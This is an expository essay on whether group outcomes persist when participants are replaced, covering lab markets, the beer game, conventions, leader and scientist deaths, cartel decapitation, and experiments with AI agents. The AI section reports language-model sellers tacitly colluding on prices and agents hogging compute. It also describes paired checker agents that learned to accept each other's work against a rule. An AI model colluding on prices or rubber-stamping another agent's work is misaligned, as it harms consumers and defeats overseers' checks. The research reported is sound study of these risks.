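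Someone who tracked only prices would conclude that the market hardly depended on who took part, but a novice who had just lost money might disagree. Nor would prices survive every replacement. Swapping all six traders for novices would amount to starting again at market 1, so the tipping number is probably five or six. (Nobody tried five.)

Prices therefore seem to depend on whether someone in the market is experienced, but not on who. The newcomers didn't have to learn the asset's value straight away, because the traders who stayed could trade against their mistakes. If two traders were replaced after every third market, and the newcomers learned as the original six had, at least four traders would always be experienced, even after all the original ones had left.

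### The same mistake from different people

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied the Beer Distribution Game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain (the factory brews its own), but the beer takes several weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed but not yet delivered costs $1 a week. The players may not discuss their plans. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight from week 5.

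Sterman had different people fill the same four roles in different games, rather than swapping players during a game. The players included undergraduates, doctoral students and senior executives. In the 11 games he analysed, orders and stocks went through a large swing lasting about 21 weeks. Retailers ran short first, and the shortage then moved up the chain. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but the factory's orders peaked at an average of 32. Stocks then piled up, and players cut their orders sharply. Most players blamed outside events, although customer demand had changed only once.

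Sterman kept 11 of 48 games and discarded the rest because they had serious bookkeeping errors. If careless bookkeepers also order differently, the remaining games may look more alike than the full set would. But the pattern is probably too strong to be explained by this selection.

Sterman proposed that players use roughly this rule, with orders never falling below zero:

Order = expected demand + α × [(target stock − stock) + β × (target on the way − beer on the way)]

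Here α is the share of a shortage that the player tries to make up each week, and β is how fully the player takes into account beer that is already on the way. Suppose a wholesaler expects demand of 8 cases and wants 12 in stock and 32 on the way, but has 4 in stock and 40 on the way. If α is one half, the wholesaler orders 8 cases when counting all the beer on the way (β = 1) and 12 when ignoring it (β = 0). A wholesaler who ignores it may order 12 again next week because the extra beer still hasn't arrived. Sterman compared this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes. On average, the rule explained 71 percent of the variation in a player's orders.

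He then replaced the players with computer programs in two ways. Programs that followed the rule as fitted to each player reduced costs by only about 5 percent, mainly because they were steadier than the people. Programs that used the best settings for the rule had costs about a tenth as high as the players', with no more information. The swings therefore persist when the players are replaced by others who order as most people do, but not when better decision-makers replace everyone in the chain. The delays make over-ordering expensive, but players can still avoid it.

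In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players in the beer game how likely each level of demand was and removed the usual operational causes of the swings, but the swings remained. Fu and Gonzalez, however, found that players improved significantly when they repeated the game. The results may therefore look independent of who plays partly because so many of the players are beginners.

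### Overturning a convention

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how many committed people it takes to change what a group does. They recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Each person typed a name for it, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see the rest of the group, but every group soon settled on one name.

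The experimenters then introduced confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25 percent or more, most of the others switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. In a group of 24, those shares are five people and six. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the minority succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

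A simple model reproduces these results fairly well. In the model, each person remembers roughly the last 12 rounds and picks the name most likely to match the next partner's. If people remember fewer rounds, a smaller minority is enough. Centola and colleagues stressed that 25 percent is not a universal figure, because their participants had no attachment to the names they used, whereas people often care about their conventions. When the researchers gave the simulated people a bias towards the old name, the minority needed to be only slightly larger. However, that bias may not capture how strongly people defend a religion or a language.

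After a disturbance, groups that had agreed on one name largely agreed on another. The payments for matching probably make agreement likely whoever takes part, while the particular name depends on what people remember from earlier rounds. It took about a quarter of the group to change the name.

### Finding out what preserves an outcome

If replacing people makes little difference, an investigator can look for the reason by changing something else, such as the rules, while drawing people from the same population. In an experiment by Insko and colleagues, which Mesoudi and Whiten also review, groups made different kinds of paper models that were worth more in combination. In one version, the groups could trade. In the other, one group could confiscate what the others had made. One member of each group left from time to time in both versions. The groups that traded freely produced and earned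 more, because those facing confiscation responded with sabotage, strikes and slowdowns. Since membership kept changing in both versions, the rules are the most likely explanation for the difference.

The trading groups also developed a habit of letting the longest-serving member take charge. The role of leader therefore passed from person to person without an election, much like the place at the front of the group in Critch's walk to the restaurant.

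Experimenters can also change what newcomers can learn. Schotter and Sopher had successive pairs play a game in which both players gained by making the same choice, but they disagreed about which choice was better. When each pair received advice from the pair before, conventions formed and lasted for long periods. When pairs saw only a record of past choices and earnings, their choices kept fluctuating. The rules and the kind of people were the same, so the conventions depended on what each pair told the next.

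Replacing the participants may leave the outcome unchanged because the new people are similar to the old ones. This explanation is the easiest to miss, because experimenters tend to recruit substitutes from the same place as the original participants. Two groups of students from one university may behave alike for reasons that would not apply to farmers or retired people. To test for similarity, an investigator has to draw replacements from a wider pool, for instance by putting practised players into the beer game.

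Swapping people can also have an effect in itself, whoever comes in. In a 1955 experiment, Rose and Felton asked groups to interpret ink blots and moved people between some of the groups. The groups that kept the same members produced more new interpretations, perhaps because people who moved could repeat what they had said before. A good experiment would therefore include a control swap, in which a similar person replaces the one who leaves. In the bubble experiment, the replacements would have been traders who had gained their experience in another group. Without this control, it is hard to tell how much of the extra trading came from inexperience and how much from having strangers in the market.

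The remedy depends on which of these explanations is right. If the rules of the competition keep the battery firms racing, replacing their managers will achieve little. If new managers learn to race from their colleagues, replacing a whole management team at once might work where gradual turnover would not. If every candidate has come from the same few business schools, hiring from elsewhere may be enough.

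### Selection and exit

In the experiments with random traders, planted judgements and novice investors, the experimenters decided who left and who came in. Real participants often leave because they have failed, and whoever chooses their successors does so for a reason. The Production Web relies on this kind of selection, which an experiment that keeps every role filled cannot measure.

In the bubble experiment, for example, traders received a new allotment of cash and assets at the start of every market, so novices who did badly in one would have started the next on the same terms as everyone else. In a real market they would have less money to trade with and might give up, which could make prices more stable. But rising prices could also attract new novices. A laboratory session of two and a half hours cannot show which effect would be stronger over ten years.

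Random traders would face similar pressure. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used machine learning to search for strategies that outperform simple random ones, and found profitable alternatives. A market open to better traders would therefore be unlikely to stay full of random ones. Gode and Sunder's result describes how the auction performs with random traders, but it doesn't cover who would be trading after years of competition.

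One advantage of small groups is that replacing four traders out of six is a severe disturbance. But chance and personality also have more influence in a group that small, which makes it harder to predict how often a large market would behave the same way.

Some experiments have let people choose which group to join. Mesoudi and Whiten describe one by Gürerk and colleagues in which people contributed to a common fund and could join either a group whose members could punish those who did not contribute or a group without punishment. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first, but nearly everyone had moved there by the end. Researchers who assigned people to fixed groups would not have seen this shift. Mesoudi and Whiten suggest also letting unsuccessful groups die out.

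An experiment on competitive pressure could do the same with companies. Players would run companies that could go bankrupt, and investors would choose who replaced them. A second version, in which cautious companies could not fail, would help show whether any decline in safety standards depended on which companies survived.

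## Experiments that swap the AI model

An experimenter can run the same game hundreds of times with AI agents and change only the participants. The agents in most of these experiments are language models, which receive the rules and a record of earlier rounds as text and reply with a move. An experimenter can also save a game partway through and resume it from the same point with a different participant, which is impossible with people.

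An experimenter can replace a participant with another copy of the same model or with a different model, or mix several models in one group. A process that continues after copies are swapped may stop when the model changes.

### Copies make poor replacements

A copy has the same training as the agent it replaces, so it usually behaves the same way. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran simulated markets with four sellers, using the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models. In the first round, with no history to go on, Gemini sellers charged 3.00 and Claude sellers charged 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Replacing one Gemini seller with another at that point would not have changed the price.

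Copies of a model can also make the same mistake together. A price of about 2.05 would have maximized the four sellers' joint profit. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half of what they would have earned under ordinary competition. None of the 20 all-Claude markets stayed that far above the most profitable price. An investigator who replaced the Gemini sellers only with other Gemini sellers could wrongly attribute the model's tendency to the market.

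Suppose each of four sellers has a 10 percent chance of making some mistake. All four make it in 1 market in 10,000 if they err independently, but in 1 market in 10 if they always err together. The Efron-Stein guarantee about joint replacement assumes that the participants are independent, so it doesn't apply to a group whose failures are correlated in this way.

Swapping one copy of a model for another copy of the same model is still useful. The new copy has no memory of earlier rounds, and it may also act differently by chance because language models choose their words partly at random. If both copies have the same set-up and the outcome changes after the swap, the cause is memory or chance. The set-up must match because it can also affect the outcome. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that prices depend on how sellers deploy a model, as well as on the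 model and its instructions.

### Cooperation depends on the model

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, and must avoid using it up. Only the most capable models managed this, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The same year, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which a gift was worth more to the recipient than to the giver. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, and newcomers could learn from their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and those earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. Every group replaced its members by the same rule, so the rule can't explain the difference in earnings.

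*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve models that anyone can download. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two agents gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In another, four agents each decide how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits them all. The table shows the averages for four models of different sizes from the Qwen3 family.

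| Model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share contributed, first round | Share contributed, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (largest) | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B (smallest) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing the 8B model with the related 4B model would end cooperation in the first game but change nothing in the second. The 4B model contributed everything to the common fund in the second game, so general selfishness doesn't explain the difference. An investigator can't assume that related models are interchangeable, or that a model that cooperates in one game will cooperate in another.

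Small changes in the instructions can matter as much as a change of model. When Bin Tareaf listed the two possible actions in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less often. An experimenter who compares two models using one wording may therefore be measuring how each responds to that wording. A better test would use several wordings and check whether the difference between the models persists.

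Some evidence suggests that models trained to reason at length before answering contribute less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 models had trouble cooperating in a public goods game, while some ordinary models cooperated at high levels. In Bin Tareaf's study, telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points. But the only model in that study trained to reason cooperated 73 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, and it completed just one public goods run, too few for a comparison. These results show that reasoning can reduce cooperation, but not that it generally does.

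### Patterns that recur across models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 language-model agents play a naming game like the one Centola and colleagues used with people, choosing names from a list of ten letters. Each agent's memory held only its last five games, and it had no information that it belonged to a larger group. They tested four models, three versions of Llama and one of Claude, and groups of each model came to agree on a single letter.

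The winning letter depended on the model. In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, no model showed a statistically clear preference at the start, but M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bias appeared once the agents had some history, so a test of single agents without any history would have missed it. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time, while an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 85 percent of the time.

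Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to find out how many it takes to overturn a convention.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

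The Claude figures are close to the quarter that Centola and colleagues found with people, but most of the Llama figures are far from it. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q even without any committed agents. The Llama 3 test used a larger group and a shorter memory, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. Still, the tipping number depends on the model and on which letter the group already uses.

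Bin Tareaf tested a larger set of twelve models, and only ten of them reliably formed a convention in the standard version of the game. A small version of Llama 3.1 never did, although it always did when Bin Tareaf described the agents as self-interested. He tested nine models with committed agents. Seven switched when committed agents made up between 20 and 40 percent of the group, and the other two did not switch even at 40 percent.

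Some of the agreement may come from using copies of the same model. Bin Tareaf attributes much of how quickly the agents agree to preferences they share from the start. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, seven of the eight models he retested still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes simulations of larger groups based on choice probabilities measured from each model. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. Replacing all the agents with new copies of the same model would then not change the word, but replacing them with another model might.

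Different models may also agree because they were trained on much of the same text. Critics argued that the models in the naming game could be reproducing experiments described in their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to study how groups of models behave in a well-established setting, not whether conventions emerge under arbitrary conditions. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't settle whether the four models provide independent evidence, since all of them may have been trained on descriptions of the same game.

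In 2024, Rivera and colleagues simulated international crises among eight imaginary countries, all controlled by the same language model in each simulation. All five models they tested escalated conflicts to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict. Escalation therefore persisted when every country's model was replaced at once, but the experiment couldn't show whether the others would have escalated less if one country had been run by a more cautious model.

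### Pricing programs that learn together

Some pricing programs learn by trial and error instead of from text. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been after each combination of recent prices. It tries prices at random at first, then gradually settles on those that have been most profitable. Pairs of these programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, and to punish each other for undercutting.

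Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs that trained together still keep prices above the competitive level when they change partners. They measured profits on an index where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the level two sellers would reach by maximising their joint profit. Pairs that had trained together averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on their costs. When the researchers paired each program with one from another training run, the index fell to about 0, even though the runs had the same rules, costs and learning method and differed only in their random starting values.

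Each program had learned to respond to one particular partner. Two pairs could charge the same high price but punish a price cut and return to the high price in different ways. When Eschenbaum and colleagues combined one program from each pair, the two often settled into a different pattern and never returned to the high price. If the programs stopped learning after the swap, more rounds of play didn't restore it.

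If they kept learning, they eventually regained high prices, so the high prices survive the swap over a long enough horizon. But the original training had taken more than two million rounds on average, and recovery was also slow. A shop that changes its prices once a day would need thousands of years to complete that many rounds, so for most practical purposes the outcome depends on the partner.

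The researchers also tried programs that could see only their own last price. These reached high profits only in some settings, mainly those with higher costs, but their profits hardly changed with a new partner, because they couldn't come to depend on prices they didn't see. Eschenbaum and colleagues concluded that firms might make high prices robust by coordinating the design of their programs, even if each firm trains its own separately.

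This swap changes more than swapping copies of a language model would, even though both programs use the same method. A Q-learning program gets nearly all its behavior from its own training run, while copies of a language model share the same training. For language models, the nearest equivalent would be swapping in another model trained from scratch by the same method.

### Language models as sellers

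In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) instructed two copies of a language model to value future profit and had them set prices. Prices settled 22 percent above the competitive level. When a smaller model replaced one copy, prices still settled 21 percent above that level, but took 458 rounds to do so instead of 195. When a Q-learning program replaced one copy, prices ended only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level and never stabilised.

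The prices persisted after the change in model size but not after the change to a different kind of learner. However, the two language models were closely related, as both were derived from DeepSeek-R1. The Q-learning program had trained with another Q-learning program, so it may have failed for the reason Eschenbaum and colleagues identified. Changing one seller's instructions had more effect than changing its size. When Keppo and colleagues instructed one of two otherwise identical sellers to pursue only immediate profit, prices settled just 10 percent above the competitive level.

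They also reported that the excess fell to 11 percent with four sellers and 3 percent with five. These figures are too low because they compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers, about 1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers join, and Lee puts it at 1.33 for four sellers in the same model of demand. Compared with that price, the four-seller price was about 23 percent too high, which is close to the excess with two sellers.

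Lee tested a wider range of models. The table shows seven of the eleven combinations, with 20 markets for each. The collusion index means the same as before, and a market counts as near monopoly if it scores at least 0.6.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Markets near monopoly | Markets where prices settled | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 17 | 19 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 16 | 19 | 2.29 |
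| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 5 | 14 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 4 | 0 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 19 | 20 | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 6 | 3 | 1.55 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 3 | 5 | 1.41 |

Replacing four Claude sellers with four DeepSeek sellers lowers the chance of near-monopoly profits from 85 to 25 percent, a replacement effect of 60 percentage points. Replacing only two of the Claude sellers lowers it by 55 points if the substitutes are GPT, but raises it by 10 if they are Gemini. Mixing models therefore doesn't reliably lower high prices. The average index was 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across markets with a single model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

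Two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling. Lee never replaced just one of four identical sellers, so one might also be enough. Only 5 of the markets with one seller of each model settled, but the other three sellers also differed from one another, so the single GPT seller may not explain that result.

The index for GPT is negative because the GPT sellers often charged so much that customers stopped buying, which hurt profits. In all eleven combinations, the average price was above the competitive level of 1.33. The claim that prices are too high on average therefore holds under every swap in Lee's experiment, but the claim that sellers earn near-monopoly profits fails under several.

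Even the broader outcome, high prices, does not hold across a larger pool of replacement models. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) covers nine model families in two-seller markets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept prices above the competitive level in more than 98 percent of rounds, but with one set of instructions, a small Llama model sold below cost through most of its runs. Real shops would probably stop using a model that lost money on every sale, so such a model belongs in the pool only if the question is whether the rules alone produce high prices.

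An unusual participant can also be a remedy. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, added a seller that priced at random to a market of DeepSeek models. This lowered prices more than a warning against collusion did. An extra seller would lower prices anyway, so Garra compared prices with the competitive level for a market with a random entrant, and they fell below it.

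In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful group behaviour in 15 scenarios. Sellers drifted towards high prices even though they couldn't make explicit agreements, and some agents repeatedly took the cheapest computing time and crowded out others. Warnings were often not enough to prevent such behaviour. The harmful behaviour recurred across many trials and conditions, so it wasn't a rare accident. But repeating a trial only replaces the agents with fresh copies of the same model, so it doesn't show that other models would behave the same way.

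### Replacing an agent midway

Most of the experiments so far choose the participants before play begins, but *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) replaced agents after a bad habit had formed. Two agents checked each other's work under a rule that neither could satisfy, so the only permitted verdict was rejection. Accepting usually earned more points, however, and many pairs learned to accept each other's work. Cahyono saved the state of 45 of these pairs once the habit had formed, 15 for each of three models, and resumed each from that point under different conditions.

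In the simplest swap, a copy with no memory replaced one agent. If the reward had stopped, the new agent never broke the rule in the next five rounds. The remaining agent kept accepting work in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. Both agents had the same training, so the difference came from the remaining agent's memory. When Cahyono erased both agents' memories, the habit disappeared in every case.

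If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to break the rule too. The table shows how often the pair's habit returned within five rounds, compared with pairs of new agents.

| Model | Habit returned with one old member | Habit formed with two new members |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

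For DeepSeek, the reward was enough to produce the habit even when neither agent remembered it. For the other two models, keeping an old agent made a large difference, as keeping experienced traders probably did in the bubble experiment. Replacing only one agent of a pair would therefore be a poor test of whether the reward alone produces the habit, and replacing both is more informative.

The habit also returned when the newcomer came from a different model, in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new and came from the same two models. But the newcomer's model affected how fast the habit returned. When the old agent was GPT-6-Luna, the habit returned in 12 of 15 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer and in 6 of 15 with a Gemini newcomer.

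Changing the situation worked better than changing the agents. When Cahyono made it possible to follow the rule and planted faulty work, agents with the old habit wrongly accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. The experiment covers one kind of task. The selected pairs had all formed the habit quickly, so slower pairs might drop it more easily. Cahyono also tried two market games, but new agents there had no clear tendency to compete, so the results could not separate a surviving habit from ordinary behaviour.

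*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) describes simulations in which hostile agents joined groups after 10 or 20 rounds. Groups that had cooperated at similar levels before then responded differently, because different combinations of shared expectations, individual adaptation and choice of partners had sustained their cooperation.

### Why one model family is not enough

The table shows whether the outcomes with the most evidence pass the test. "Passes" means only that the outcome usually still occurred with the models that researchers tried.

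| Outcome | New copies of the same model | A different model | A mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group agrees on a name | Passes for most models | Passes with exceptions | Not tested |
| A particular name wins | Passes in large groups | Fails | Not tested |
| Agents cooperate | Varies by model and wording | Fails | Little evidence |
| Language-model sellers earn near-monopoly profits | Passes for Claude and Gemini | Fails | Depends on the models |
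| Rule-breaking returns while the reward continues | Passes only for DeepSeek if both agents are new | Not tested with both agents replaced | Usually passes if one old member stays |

The gaps in the last column matter because real systems will often combine models from several companies. Ashery and colleagues left mixed groups for future work, and *Indirect tipping* (2026), a later study of committed agents, also used groups whose agents all ran on the same model.

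In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose a general rule that if a pattern changes when a group becomes less uniform, uniformity is probably part of the cause. If the pattern stays the same, uniformity is less likely to matter. The rule works only if the new agents differ in the relevant behavior. Switching to a closely related model may leave that behavior unchanged, as may have happened when Keppo and colleagues changed only the model's size.

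A single contrary result is stronger evidence than a single confirmation. If swapping in a competent model changes the outcome, the process depends on which model takes part, at least among a pool of models that includes that one. If the outcome persists across models from one family, the cause could be the rules of the game or something in that family's training, and more runs with the same family can't show which.

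Adding models helps less if their results are correlated. If the results of n models all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average contains as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. Twelve models with a correlation of 0.5 therefore provide as much information as fewer than two independent results. Nobody has measured this correlation for most of the outcomes in the table, and it may be high for behaviors that models learn from the same books and websites.

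An investigator should therefore choose models that differ in developer, training method and size, and include at least one participant that isn't a language model. The investigator also has to update the selection as new models come out. Many of these experiments used small or older models, and a company that replaces its pricing agent next year will probably install a model that wasn't in any of them.

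## What happens when a leader, a scientist or a company drops out

When a president dies in office, a scientist dies in mid-career, or soldiers capture a gang leader, researchers can treat the event as a natural experiment, in which circumstances decide who leaves. This lets them study, for example, how losing a president affects the economy, which nobody would let them test by removing one. The replacement comes from the pool that the country, research field or gang really draws on. But researchers can't observe what would have happened without the exit, so they have to estimate it.

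### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, asked whether a country's economic growth depends on who governs it. They couldn't simply compare growth before and after every change of leader, because growth affects who stays in power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites evidence that coups are less likely when growth is good, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. If voters replace a president during a recession and the economy then recovers, the new president will seem to have caused the recovery, even if it would have happened anyway.

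The timing of a leader's death from a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy. Jones and Olken listed 1,108 leaders who governed 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassination may be a sign that the country was already changing. Adequate growth data were available for 57 of the 77 who died naturally or in accidents.

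An unplanned exit also avoids a problem with retirements. A leader who plans to retire can wait until things are calm and a trusted successor is ready, so the handover may change less than a sudden one would. However, a death can cause a few months of confusion unrelated to the successor's abilities. Jones and Olken reduced the influence of this confusion by comparing average growth over several years before and after each death.

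They didn't ask whether growth rose or fell on average, since losing a good leader should lower growth and losing a bad one should raise it. Instead, they squared each change and compared it with the change that ordinary ups and downs would produce:

J = (1/Z) × Σᵢ (postᵢ − preᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²/T)

Here Z is the number of deaths, preᵢ and postᵢ are average growth in the T years before and after death i, and σᵢ² is the variance of yearly growth in that country. If leaders make no difference, J should be close to 1.

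Suppose growth typically varies by 5 percentage points from year to year, and T is five years. Chance alone would produce a typical change of about 3.2 points between the two periods. If leaders differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1.5 points of growth, the typical change rises to 3.8 points and J rises to about 1.45. We could not detect such a small difference from a single death, but with 57 deaths, chance alone would push J above about 1.3 only one time in twenty.

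Jones and Olken did find that growth changed more around these deaths than chance would explain. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation above average, or better than about five in six leaders, adds 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. Over ten years, that makes a country about 16 percent richer than it would otherwise have been.

Leaders' deaths affected growth in autocracies, and the effect was larger where autocrats had fewer constraints on their power. In democracies, growth didn't change detectably. This fits Plekhanov's explanation of why Louis XV's weaknesses mattered so much.

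The result for democracies may be because parliaments, courts and coalition partners leave a leader little room to affect growth, or because elections select leaders who resemble one another. Jones and Olken pointed out that their tests could miss leaders' influence if successive leaders were alike. In their model, the typical difference between a leader and the successor is proportional to √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.75, the difference is half as large as it would be between uncorrelated leaders, even if leaders have just as much power over the economy.

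A democracy where replacing the leader has little effect might still be vulnerable to an unusual leader. We can't tell from the leaders' deaths, because their successors were the kind of people the system normally produces.

The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Jones and Olken found large changes in monetary policy after leaders' deaths, but at best ambiguous evidence of changes in trade policy or in taxes and spending. They found no unusual change in wars, although wars are so rare that the sample might not have revealed one.

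### Leaders who matter, and knowing which

In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. This is compatible with Jones and Olken's findings, because we can have good evidence that leaders matter without knowing which ones did. With yearly swings of 5 points, ten years of data give a leader's average growth a margin of error of about 3 points either way. A leader would have to be about two standard deviations better or worse than average to be distinguishable from noise.

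An average can also hide a few people whom nobody could have replaced. Suppose 100 scientists die, and rivals make 98 of their unfinished discoveries as soon as the scientists would have, but the other two come 20 years late. The average delay is under five months, which makes the scientists look nearly interchangeable. If one of the late discoveries is an effective treatment, patients who go without it for those 20 years will care more about that delay than about the average.

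Hook claimed that the October Revolution needed Lenin, which would make Lenin this kind of exception. A sample of 57 deaths might include no comparable person at a comparable moment, so it gives little evidence against Hook's claim. An investigator looking for exceptions should report the largest effects as well as the average, and check whether those effects are larger than chance would produce among that many cases.

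### Research fields that lost a star

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, compared the research fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose eminent scientist had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field, but researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 percent more.

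The field's total output can hold steady or rise because outsiders outnumber collaborators. For example, if collaborators had been writing a tenth of the papers, these changes would raise the field's output by about 5 percent.

The number of papers in the fields was robust to the loss of a star, but the questions scientists pursued were less so. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership. Plekhanov made a similar point about Napoleon and the other generals, but here researchers could observe what happened once the role was free.

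The result also shows why we can't use the replacement effect to measure how much someone contributed. A star scientist may have made important discoveries and also kept others out of the field. When the star dies, the field loses any further discoveries from them but others can enter, and the two effects may nearly cancel. Some fields may also have lost work that no newcomer took up, which the average would not show.

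### Gangs that lost a boss

In 2006, Mexico's government began a campaign to capture the leaders of drug-trafficking organisations. By January 2011, its forces had captured or killed 20 of the 37 men on its most-wanted list. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) examined how homicides changed afterwards.

These removals were planned, which makes them harder to interpret than unplanned deaths. A leader may be easier to catch if the gang has already split or is fighting a rival, and in that case violence might have risen without the capture. Calderón and colleagues therefore matched each municipality where a leader was captured or killed with a group of other municipalities whose combined homicide trend had been similar before the removal, using records that went back more than a decade before the campaign. They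 then compared the two after the removal.

Violence rose after forces removed a top leader, both among traffickers and in the general population. Most of the effect on drug-related killings came in the first six months, but homicides in the rest of the population stayed high for longer. Removing lieutenants, who run the business in a particular area, seemed to raise violence only in places with valuable transport links. After either kind of removal, violence also spread to neighbouring municipalities.

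Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, studied the same policy using monthly homicide figures and newly assembled records of where each organisation operated, and also found that homicides increased after captures. *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* presents a theory in which removing a leader first weakens a criminal group and reduces violence, which returns as the group breaks up. This differs from the increase that Calderón and colleagues found in the first six months, but in both accounts removing a leader can make violence worse later.

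Gang leaders seem fairly easy to replace. Calderón and colleagues note that cartels attract people mainly through the promise of profit, so there are probably many potential leaders. Yet removing a leader had a large effect on violence, partly because there was no settled way to choose the next one. Gang members fight over the vacancy, and rival gangs attack while the gang is weak. The chain of command also breaks, and local cells may turn from moving drugs to kidnapping and extortion, which could explain why the danger lasts longer for people outside the gangs.

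When a leader is replaced, the replacement effect includes the disruption of finding a successor, which may be worse when there are many candidates. A country whose vice president takes over within the hour avoids most of this disruption. An investigator who wants to know whether a new boss behaves like the old one should wait until any fight over the succession ends, though a family living nearby has more reason to care about the fight itself.

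Researchers can make planned removals more like accidents by comparing attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed. Calderón and colleagues describe Johnston's study of insurgencies, which made this comparison and found that insurgencies were more likely to end after forces removed a leader. They also cite Price, who argued that removing a leader works only if the group depends on its leader and has trouble finding another. Price thought terrorist groups met both conditions.

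### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, the company he runs and one of those racing to build advanced AI, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. In the passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the delay is to allow time to improve alignment and protect the model from theft.

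The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how far the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay, although he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

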